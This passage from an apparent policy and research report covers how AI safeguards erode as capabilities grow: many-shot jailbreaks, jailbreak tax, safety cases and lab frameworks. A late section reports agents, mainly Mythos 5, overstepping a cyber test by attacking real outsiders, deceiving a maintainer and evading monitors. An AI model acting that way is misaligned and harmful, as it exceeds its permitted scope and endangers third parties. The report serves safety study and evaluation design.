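All three companies retest when a model becomes much more capable, but they keep some discretion over how large a gain counts. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian rules, OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models. The last column of the table applies each policy's wording to a model whose context window grows while its weights stay the same.

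| Company | Routine checks | Other triggers | Would a longer context window count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or internal use of a significantly riskier one | Not clearly, so the change might wait for the next report |
| OpenAI | A review every six months | A new frontier model, or a significant new feature that makes earlier reports inapplicable | Yes, if OpenAI considers it a significant new feature |
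| Google DeepMind | A check for capability gains after further training | A new frontier model, or gains that could undermine the case for accepting its risks | Perhaps not, if the model has had no further training |

Google DeepMind checks for capability gains partly with general benchmarks. If those benchmarks use short prompts, a model will score the same before and after its context window grows. OpenAI can skip the six-month update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, so it also needs a test that would detect the change.

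Anthropic's earlier policy, from October 2024, had a more mechanical trigger. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also counts better methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. A trigger based on training scale would also miss a longer context window if extending it took little or no extra training.

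### Should general abilities have thresholds?

The argument for tracking general abilities is that a dangerous-capability score is weak evidence of how well a safeguard will hold. Suppose two models know the same amount about dangerous viruses and have had the same safety training, but one learns twice as fast from examples in its prompt. They would score the same on a virology test and might receive the same safeguards, even though an attacker using a long prompt would find the faster learner easier to jailbreak.

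The obvious objection is that people find models useful because they can learn a task from a few examples, read a whole archive and reason through a hard problem. Today's leading models would exceed any threshold for these abilities that was low enough to give warning, and so would every good model that follows.

A capability threshold would also restrict some well-defended models and miss some poorly defended ones. The UK AI Security Institute found that general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack.

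European law already has a general threshold of this kind, which shows how quickly one can go out of date. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code wrote that they had expected the resulting duties to fall on about 5 to 15 companies. The threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed, and the chairs warned that it might soon stop picking out the right ones.

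How much this matters depends on what happens when a model crosses the threshold. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If a similar commitment applied to a threshold for in-context learning, a company might have to pause work because its model had become better at learning to translate.

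But crossing a threshold can simply trigger a test. If a model can undermine safeguards and is also dangerous in one of the tracked areas, OpenAI's framework requires evidence that the safeguards hold up against that ability. The framework also states that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. Its five criteria for a fully tracked danger suggest keeping general abilities in a separate category, since a tracked danger must have a plausible path to severe harm, and a general ability such as learning from examples has no such path on its own.

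OpenAI has since tied a safeguard to a model's general capability. After a security incident in the summer of 2026, it began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is expensive, adding roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, but the rule doesn't limit how capable a model may become.

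OpenAI's proposal for the whole industry goes further. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would judge general thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. A company that couldn't do so would have to stop, so the threshold could act as a cap. The proposal doesn't specify where to set the thresholds.

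For abilities that matter to jailbreaks, a trigger for retesting seems the better choice, because a company can often fix the safeguard without changing the ability. The retest still has to be able to delay the release, or at least the new feature, or the company would have no reason to fix anything. Open models need stricter treatment because their developers cannot recall them.

### What to measure

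The practices in the table would show whether a safeguard remains effective as a model's abilities grow. Some are already company policy, and others are inferred from the experiments on the five capabilities.

| Practice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Measure how fast harmful answers become likelier as examples are added, as well as how likely they are | Inference from the many-shot results |
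| Run harmless and harmful versions of a test side by side | Researchers' method; using it to decide on releases is an inference |
| Record the probability of harmful answers as well as the success rate | Researchers' method; using it to decide on releases is an inference |
| Test at the largest context window and highest reasoning effort on sale | OpenAI does this for dangerous capabilities; doing it for safeguards is an inference |
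| Test with safeguards on and off | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Measure a model's skill at attacking other models | Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing persuasion; testing actual attacks before every release is an inference |
| Retest when the context window grows, even if the model is unchanged | OpenAI retests after significant new features; singling out the context window is an inference |

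The speed of learning matters because two models that look equally safe at one prompt length can behave very differently at a longer one. Suppose that after 400 examples, models A and B both give a typical harmful answer a probability of one in 60,000, which is a negative log-likelihood of 11. Suppose also that both follow the power law for many-shot attacks with a floor of zero, and that the exponent is 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. With 4,000 examples, the negative log-likelihood falls to 11/10^0.2, or about 6.9, for A and 11/10^0.4, or about 4.4, for B. The probability of the harmful answer is then about one in 1,000 for A and one in 80 for B.

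A developer who only counted successes after 400 examples would probably see none from either model. The probabilities show the difference early. The equation has three unknowns, so the developer needs results from more than three prompt lengths to check that it fits. The developer also needs a few tests at full length, because some models switch abruptly from refusing to complying.

A harmless version of the same test helps explain any change. If adding examples raises the probability of both harmless and harmful answers faster than it did in the previous model, the new model has probably become a better learner and its safeguards have not kept up. If the probability rises faster only for harmful answers, general learning ability is not the cause, and the developer should look for something that went wrong in safety training. The best result is a model that learns faster from harmless examples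 and no faster from harmful ones.

Probabilities are harder to use with reasoning models. The chance of a given answer depends on the reasoning the model has written before it, so the developer has to sample many chains of thought and average over them. The model's probabilities also don't account for the effect of the classifiers around it. These probabilities are useful as an early warning, but a release decision still needs success rates for the whole product.

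OpenAI runs its dangerous-capability tests at the highest settings because an attacker would choose them. But safeguards can be weaker at lower settings, since more reasoning often helps a model refuse. One attack on OpenAI's early reasoning models worked best at moderate effort. Safeguard tests should include the highest settings and several lower ones. Testing three levels of reasoning effort with four prompt lengths makes 12 combinations, few enough to run automatically.

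Testing with safeguards off shows how much harm a model could do, and testing with them on shows how much of that ability an attacker can reach. To measure the first, OpenAI uses a version of the model that almost never refuses. Google DeepMind likewise assesses a model's risk without safeguards before it assesses the risk that remains with them. A test with the model's own refusals on and the classifiers off is also worth running, because a strong classifier could otherwise hide that refusals are getting weaker from one model to the next.

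Existing thresholds mostly don't cover skill at attacking other models. Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation concerns people's beliefs and behaviour, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. Neither company has a threshold for talking another model out of a refusal. Anthropic has a related goal. It wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to look for them.

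Before releasing a new model, a company could remove the model's refusals in a secure setting and have it attack the older models the company still sells, which are most at risk from a stronger attacker. If the new model easily breaks their safeguards, the company can strengthen or withdraw those models before the release.

### A release with a longer context window

Suppose a company sells a model with a context window of 100,000 tokens and wants to raise the limit to a million. The company has already trained the model to handle the longer window, so the weights will stay the same. If each example takes 250 tokens, an attacker could use 4,000 examples instead of 400.

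The company could do the work in this order, with the cheap tests first:

1. Decide what would delay the change. Here the company will not sell any prompt length at which more than 1% of harmful tasks succeed against the whole product. OpenAI similarly sets a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. Fixing the limit in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.
2. Measure the probability of harmful answers on short many-shot prompts and forecast it for 4,000 examples. Do the same with harmless examples.
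3. Repeat the dangerous-capability tests with safeguards off, a full window and maximum reasoning. A model that can read a hundred scientific papers at once may give more dangerous help than one that can read ten.
4. Give the model harmful and harmless tasks at several prompt lengths, first without the classifiers and then with them. Include many-shot attacks and the strongest attacking model available.

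If the model behaves like model B in the earlier example, the forecast in step 2 will be poor. That alone shouldn't delay the change, because the classifiers may stop the attack, but the company should spend more of its testing budget on long many-shot prompts. If the company found a new dangerous capability in step 3, it would delay the change until it had added the safeguards its policy requires.

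The next table gives invented results from step 4 for tasks surrounded by ordinary text. The assumption is that when the model doesn't refuse a harmful task, it is as likely to complete it as a harmless one.

| Prompt length (tokens) | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed without classifiers | Share of those that classifiers stop | Harmful tasks completed with classifiers |
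|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98% | 90% | 1.8% | 90% | 0.2% |
| 300,000 | 96% | 88% | 3.5% | 80% | 0.7% |
| 1 million | 80% | 85% | 17% | 60% | 6.8% |

At a million tokens, the product is far over the 1% limit, so the company should delay the longer window. The model can still do almost all its harmless tasks at that length, but it refuses less often and the classifiers miss more. If the company had tested only the model's usefulness, the upgrade would have looked successful.

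The company might want to sell a 300,000-token window in the meantime, since the measured rate there is 0.7%. If it ran 300 harmful tasks at that length, that rate would come from only two successes, and the true rate could easily be as high as 2%. With a measured rate of 0.7%, it would need roughly 3,000 tasks to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 1%.

To launch the full context window, the company could train the model to refuse in longer prompts, have the classifiers read long texts in overlapping pieces, or offer the window only to identity-verified customers. It would then have to repeat the tests at every length, because training that fixes refusals at a million tokens may change them at 10,000. It should also check how often the product refuses harmless work.

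The results would have been harder to interpret if the model had completed only 10% of its harmless tasks at a million tokens. The product might then have met the 1% limit because the model was confused, and the next improvement in its use of long contexts could have removed that protection. The company could then launch the longer window, but it should repeat the tests before it releases any such improvement. OpenAI similarly treats every one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users keep finding better ways to elicit them.

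## What a safety case can claim when safeguards depend on capability

A company that has tested its safeguards still has to argue, in a safety case, that the results show a release is safe. If the evidence comes from an older model, a weaker attacker or shorter prompts, the argument may not hold for the product the company is selling.

### Two forms of argument about misuse

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes two forms of safety case that Google DeepMind uses for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't cause a given harm and so needs no special safeguards. The evidence is a low score on dangerous-capability evaluations. Once a model can cause the harm, the developer needs a control case, which must show that safeguards keep attackers from using the ability. The main evidence for a control case is red-teaming.

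An inability case no longer holds once a model becomes capable enough, which can happen without new training. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times by letting models use tools and reason step by step, among other techniques. Developers therefore set a buffer, measured in training compute or months, and prepare safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. Nobody has settled how hard testers should try to bring out an ability before concluding that a model lacks it.

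A control case can still hold after a model becomes dangerous, but further capability gains can weaken its evidence. Suppose a red team failed to break last year's model. That result reflects the model's context window, its skill at reading disguised requests, and the attack tools available at the time. A successful attack this year would not contradict the old result, but the old result would no longer support a release.

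Red-teaming can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues write that more research is needed to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

### An example case, step by step

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to fill this gap in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They write out a full control case for an imaginary company whose AI assistant could give meaningful help with some large-scale harm. The company has to show that, with its safeguards in place, the assistant does not raise the expected harm above a limit.

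The case begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and how. Here, they are novices who have little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend more than two weeks on an attempt. Experts then argue that the assistant could raise risk above the limit only by helping such people along one route, and they write a set of harmful requests to represent that route. A more capable model might open a second route, or give useful help to people who are already skilled.

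Next, a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil those requests. The company records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. The test is meant to overstate the danger. Members are better at jailbreaking than most novices, and the company pays them for success. They can use other AI models, buy jailbreaks on black markets, and start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need answers to particular ones. The company adds a time penalty instead of banning red-team accounts, because bans would make the results erratic. It bases the penalty on how long a separate team took to get around its bans and identity checks.

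Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the same model would give without safeguards. These scores account for the jailbreak tax in the safety case, because an answer made worse by the jailbreak gets a low score and the attacker has to spend more time. A company that reused those scores for a more capable model could overestimate this protection.

The company then turns red-team hours into an estimate of risk. In Clymer and colleagues' model, the expected damage per year is:

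risk = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. To find the harm the product adds, the company calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

Safeguards lower the risk by making attempts take longer:

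p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests per day needs r/Q days to make r requests. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those requests past the safeguards. After that time, the attacker has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model, but fewer people are willing to continue for that long.

Suppose that 10 people a year attempt the harm, that each needs answers to 60 requests, and that anyone who gets all the answers has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting the answers takes 30 days at two requests a day. If half of the people would persist for that long, the expected number of successes is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 a year, or one every two years. If the safeguards add 90 days and only 5% of the people would persist for 120 days, the expected number falls to one every 20 years.

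Now suppose the company lengthens the context window, which gives the model no more dangerous knowledge but lets attackers get past the same safeguards in 15 days instead of 90. If 40% of attackers would persist for 45 days, the expected number rises to one every two and a half years, eight times the previous estimate.

The last part of the case covers the period after release. The red team keeps working, and the company promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of learning that risk is on course to exceed the limit. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, risk took three months to exceed the limit, because the attackers still needed time to finish their projects.

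The simulation assumes a jailbroken assistant is as helpful as one with no safeguards, so it doesn't rely on a jailbreak tax. But its result depends on how fast the assistant helps people work. If the next model let them work four times as fast, and the delay shrank in proportion, risk would cross the limit in about three weeks, before the company's month was up. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't cover harms that take only a few days.

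The table lists what each step holds fixed and what could put it out of date.

| Step | What it holds fixed | What could put it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Model and attacker | A model that opens new routes to harm or helps experts; novices with better AI tools |
| Red-team hours | Model, attacker and context length | A longer context window; a stronger attacking model |
| Scores for jailbroken answers | Model | A model that loses less ability under a jailbreak |
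| Risk estimate | Model and attacker | Better answers, so that people need fewer requests; more people trying |
| One month to respond | Model | A model that helps people finish sooner |

Continued red-teaming accounts for some of these changes. If the red team can use every new attack tool that novices can, its results will show the effect of those tools. Red-teaming can't correct an old estimate of how helpful the unprotected model is, because that estimate comes from separate dangerous-capability evaluations.

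The example case also contains some inability arguments. It relies partly on the claim that language models can't fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, which it uses to argue that the assistant will behave in use as it did in testing. The work it cites for this claim is from 2024. A control case can therefore stop being valid because a model has become able to deceive its testers, even if the safeguards against users haven't weakened.

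### Reusing an old discount

The simplest way growing capability can undermine a safety case is through an outdated measurement. For example, a company might measure the jailbreak tax on one model and use it to lower its estimate of how much help an attacker could get, then release a better model and apply the same reduction without measuring again.

Zhu and colleagues found that, on harmless science questions, jailbroken Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 66.9% of its normal accuracy on average, and Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning kept 92.3%. A company that applied Haiku's discount to Opus would have to multiply its estimate by 1.38 (92.3 / 66.9) to correct it.

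The newer model will usually also be better at the task. The next table uses a hypothetical rise in normal accuracy from 50% to 70%.

| | Normal accuracy | Share kept under a jailbreak | Accuracy under a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | 66.9% | 33% |
| Newer model, old discount | 70% | 66.9% | 47% |
| Newer model, measured discount | 70% | 92.3% | 65% |

The attacker's accuracy almost doubles, from 33% to 65%. A company that updated only the normal accuracy would notice less than half of the increase.

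A loss expressed as a percentage of the normal score can shrink because the normal score has risen. Here the average loss also fell in absolute terms, from 20.4 to 7.1 percentage points, so a higher normal score isn't the main explanation.

The calculation uses an average over many jailbreaks, but an attacker would choose one that works. Under the strongest automated attack, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only about 2% of its accuracy. The same loss would leave the newer model in the table at 69%, but a loss of 40%, as in the test of an agent working in cipher, would leave it at 42%. The right discount depends on the attack and the task, and both companies and attackers may misjudge it.

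Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a model helps an attacker. Suppose a project has five steps, and the attacker needs a correct answer at each one but can't tell right from wrong. At 33% accuracy, all five answers will be right about 0.4% of the time. At 65%, they will be right about 11% of the time, so doubling the accuracy makes success 27 times as likely. But if the attacker can check each answer and ask again, the average number of tries per step only falls from about 3 to 1.5, which may hardly matter over a project that takes months.

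Some projects also depend mostly on laboratory skill, materials or money, and better answers wouldn't much help someone who lacks those. Human uplift trials, in which people attempt a difficult task with a model's help, measure its usefulness more directly, but they can't safely cover the most dangerous projects from start to finish. Test scores can show that an old risk estimate is out of date, but a safety case needs other evidence to establish how much the risk has changed.

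### Remedies and their costs

Zhu and colleagues recommend the easiest remedy, which is to assume that a jailbroken model is as useful as an unprotected one. The only exception is when a company has measured how much less useful a particular jailbreak makes a particular model on a particular task. Results from the automated attack give little reason to expect that better classifiers would force attackers into jailbreaks that do more damage to the answers. When Zhu and colleagues compared versions of the attack that fooled the classifier to different degrees, the more successful ones reduced accuracy no more than the others.

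Dropping the discount overstates the risk when jailbreaks do make the answers worse, as they may in long agent tasks. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations with too many cautious assumptions can "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. A company might hold back a useful product, or its staff might learn to ignore the warnings. Still, the assumption requires no extra work, and a company that finds it too strict can do the measurements instead.

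A company can also state a margin and the capability level at which it runs out. Suppose experts judge a product acceptable as long as a jailbroken model scores below 50% on some test. If a jailbroken model keeps 66.9% of its normal accuracy, the safety case holds until normal accuracy reaches 75%. If it keeps 92.3%, the case fails at 54%, and against the strongest automated attack it fails at 51%. A company that relied on the oldest figure, 66.9%, would think a model with 55% normal accuracy had a 20-point margin, although the case would already have failed under the other two.

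The limit is hard to choose because nobody knows exactly what score corresponds to an unacceptable risk. A cautious limit will also stop some releases that would have been safe. Even so, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the European code already has companies decide in advance what levels of risk are acceptable and report how each model meets them.

Companies are less precise about what evidence would be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a score of 50% on this point. It commends OpenAI for listing ways to test its safeguards, but notes that the list contains only "potential" tests and doesn't cover the highest level of danger. It also recommends that OpenAI describe what would show that its safeguards against misaligned models are sufficient.

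A margin helps most with new models, but an expiry date is more useful for a model that stays the same while attackers improve. Without one, the developer may see no reason to review the safety case when a stronger attacker appears. Clymer and colleagues' case in effect expires every month, because it only claims to bound the risk one month ahead.

A date alone can come too late, so the case should also lapse early if something important changes:

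- The company changes the model, its safeguards, its context window or its maximum reasoning effort.
- Someone releases a much better attacking model.
- A universal jailbreak becomes public.
- A new test result falls outside the range the case predicted.

Each renewal takes time from skilled red-teamers, and the company must be willing to restrict a product that customers depend on if it can't renew the case in time. An expiry date has little effect on an open model, because the developer can't recall it. Clymer and colleagues leave open models out of their case. They suggest that developers might instead argue that society can withstand the misuse, for example because AI has helped to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

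The most durable remedy is to base the safety case on a safeguard that doesn't share the weakness. Shah and colleagues recommend combining several ways of detecting misuse, because they tend to fail in somewhat different circumstances. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. If half of the attacks that get past the first also get past the second, 5% get past both. The research available to them in 2025 had not measured the size of this benefit.

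An identity check doesn't depend on whether the model or a classifier can read a cipher, so better decoding won't weaken it. A company can also offer dangerous abilities only to vetted users, or switch a suspicious user to a weaker model. These measures shut out some legitimate researchers and require people to give up some privacy. They also have weaknesses, such as stolen accounts. The example case relies partly on expert judgement here, because a red team can't legally try everything a criminal would.

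Another option is to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model so that a jailbreak can't expose it. Researchers disagree about whether existing methods remove knowledge or only make it harder to access. Even complete removal might not last as the model's other abilities grow, since a model with a long context window could relearn some of the material from documents an attacker supplies.

### Can a forecast count as evidence?

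To set a margin or an expiry date, a company has to predict how the risk will change as prompts get longer, models improve or attackers become more skilled. Several experiments on these capabilities produced curves that seem usable for such predictions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for testing this kind of evidence, to an inability case about cyberattacks. The company first builds the strongest argument it can. It then looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt part of the argument, and must answer each one or openly accept the remaining risk.

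Suppose a company measures its model on short prompts, fits a curve, and concludes that attacks will succeed less than 1% of the time with a million-token prompt. Three types of defeater could apply:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, someone tests million-token prompts and finds that 5% of attacks succeed.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. The judge that scored the short prompts might have missed a quarter of the successful attacks.
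- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from evidence to claim. The measurements and the fit may both be good, but if the model switches abruptly from refusing to complying, a curve fitted before the switch won't predict it.

The last type is the most serious for forecasts, because more data of the same kind can't resolve it. A thousand extra tests on short prompts would make the curve more precise without showing that it continues to a million tokens. Only tests at or near that length can show this, and a company that has run them hardly needs the forecast for that product.

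Barrett and colleagues also show how quickly small doubts compound. In one fragment of the cyberattack case, seven parts all had to be true. If the parts are independent, confidence in the whole fragment is the product of the confidence in each part. With 90% confidence in every part, confidence in the whole is 0.9^7, or 48%. To reach 95% overall, each part needs about 99.3%. A full safety case has many more parts, and Barrett and colleagues expect claims about the future to be the hardest to support this strongly.

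No forecast about safeguards comes close to 99.3%. The two forecasts for human attackers against the same future model differed by a factor of almost five. The strictest test of the many-shot curves covered only very small models.

The 99.3% figure illustrates how doubts accumulate and isn't a standard that companies must meet. The parts of a real case are seldom independent, and two separate lines of support can make a claim more certain than either would alone. Specialists also distrust such numbers. In interviews with 19 practitioners that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed putting figures on confidence negatively and only one viewed it positively. The developers of Assurance 2.0 themselves advise using the results mainly to compare arguments and find the weakest parts.

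A company can still use forecasts in a safety case if it treats alarming and reassuring ones differently. A forecast that attacks will soon succeed is a defeater, and the company should delay the release until it has tested the prediction. A reassuring forecast doesn't justify skipping the test, because the company may release a dangerous product if the forecast is wrong. Delaying a release over a mistaken alarming forecast loses the company only some time and money.

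A company can also make a weaker claim, which Barrett and colleagues point out is easier to support with confidence. To claim that attacks will fail at a million tokens, the company must be nearly certain about the shape of the curve. It could instead claim that attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time up to 300,000 tokens, and that it expects a rate between 1% and 10% at a million. The company can support this claim despite a good deal of doubt, and it is enough for the decision-maker to conclude that the longer window shouldn't be sold yet.

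Barrett and colleagues propose the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about conditions outside the product that the developer can't control. One example is another company releasing a model that is better at attacks. The developer can't prevent the release or know when it will happen, so the safety case has to include a way of noticing it and a plan for responding.

That plan depends on people as well as measurements, because the example case assumes that the company will restrict its own product if it can't fix the safeguards within a month. Barrett and colleagues asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, about a similar promise in the cyberattack case. The panel estimated a 67% chance that companies would have reasons not to shut a system down. That estimate is weak evidence because it comes from an old, small model, but the doubt is reasonable, and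 measuring attack success can't resolve it.

### Safety before and after release

Britain's nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and they later spread to aviation, cars and healthcare. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. In their view, most AI safety cases amount to saying that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe mainly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and testing before release is only one step in that process.

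The criticism applies only partly to Clymer and colleagues' safety case. They call a safety case an ongoing process and keep testing after release. But their argument starts with a finished model and barely covers the decisions that made it dangerous or hard to protect.

Design decisions matter for safeguards that depend on capability. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to control it. A company that keeps the context window short eliminates the longest many-shot attacks, while one that offers a million-token window has to control them with training and classifiers. The company may have good commercial reasons for the longer window, but a safety case that begins after that choice won't show that a shorter window was an option.

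A safety case maintained throughout a product's life would also allow a fairer test of forecasts. Before training a new model, the company could record its predictions of how fast the model will learn from harmful examples and how much ability it will lose when jailbroken, then compare them with the results. A curve that had correctly predicted the results for the last four models would deserve more trust than one fitted to those results afterwards, though a new training method could still break the pattern.

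Writing predictions down early also guards against bias. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who worries that writing a safety case puts researchers "in the frame of trying to argue why a model is safe". Someone in that position could try several equally plausible curves and keep the one that makes the model look safest. Barrett and colleagues propose assigning other people, including some from outside the company, to find defeaters. This works only if those people see the curves the company rejected as well as the one it chose.

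Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. Other industries try to prevent this by naming a risk owner, who must either accept the remaining risk or commit more resources to reducing it. For a model with a new million-token context window, that person would sign off on the claim that attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time with the specific safeguards, attackers and prompt lengths the company tested. The document would also give the date the claim expires and the changes that would end it sooner.

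## Running and publishing tests that are also attacks

A safety case for a powerful model depends on tests in which the safeguards are off and the attacker is determined. Such a test can do damage while it runs, and readers can learn the attack from a published account of the test.

The experiments on examples, long prompts and ciphers were fairly safe to run, because the models only wrote text and the researchers decided who saw it. An agent with tools can act on any system it can reach, so a test of its hacking ability needs much stronger containment.

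### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models in 122 runs to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

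In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all runs within an hour. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for days. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

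Mythos 5 did not have to break out of its test environment because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, which a human attacker would also have. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor guide to how often other tests would go wrong. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online.

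AISI names several causes. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. That mistake doesn't explain every attack, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still attacked outsiders. Nobody had told the agent to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

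The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A company makes a similar mistake when it assumes a new model has the same jailbreak tax as an old one.

### Replaying the test safely

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the model in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the task from just before the attack and used a simulator to produce all tool responses, so nothing the model did reached the internet. They also added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

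After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Testers normally put such instructions in the prompt, where a model might follow them more reliably, but the result is a strong reason not to use an instruction as the only barrier.

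Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. So a tester can't establish that an agent is safe to run by asking it which actions would be wrong.

Reading the agent's reasoning may not be enough either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of runs with an attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 also often gave bad reasons for concluding that its target was simulated, and a monitor that accepts those reasons will let the attack continue. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

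Simulation prevents harm to outsiders, but it makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it too often recognised that it was in a simulation. A model might behave better or worse in the real world than in a test it recognises. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated, since Mythos 5 also said that real people were simulated.

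AISI tested Astra this way before the model's public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Testers learned this without putting another software project at risk.

### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, which staff must now justify for each test, and added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. It had also reassessed how it designs tests, and it planned to check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

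A tester can also connect an agent to the internet by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

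Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from January 2026, and the company didn't find that case until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Good records let a company discover an incident and notify the people affected, but a discovery seven months later comes too late to stop the attack.

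Australian government guidance published in November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards, and the replays of the July incident support that warning.

Containment can make a test understate the danger, because an agent without internet access may fail at a task that a real attacker's agent could complete. Testers can reduce this gap by giving the agent copies of the tools and websites it needs. Some gap will remain, so they should treat the score as a lower bound rather than restore internet access.

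### What researchers choose to withhold

After a test, researchers have to decide how much to publish. Before releasing the many-shot paper in 2024, Anthropic told other AI developers about the attack in confidence. It then described the method openly, arguing that the attack was simple enough for others to discover soon. FAR.AI also disclosed its findings privately to the companies whose products it had tested. Its public leaderboard shows how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found and how much it would cost to find one.

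*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends that biology benchmarks test skills that could help an attacker while revealing as little dangerous information as possible. Two of its three tasks for agents use well-documented laboratory methods. The third tests whether an agent can disguise a DNA order so that suppliers' safety checks miss it, and no published method exists for that.

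The prompt for the third task is also sensitive because Liu and colleagues wrote it to hide the task's purpose from the model, so a version that worked would be a jailbreak as well as a biology test. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the task's purpose and refused every time. Withholding a prompt like this would only slightly limit other researchers, because they could still repeat the other two tasks.

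### The MLCommons benchmark

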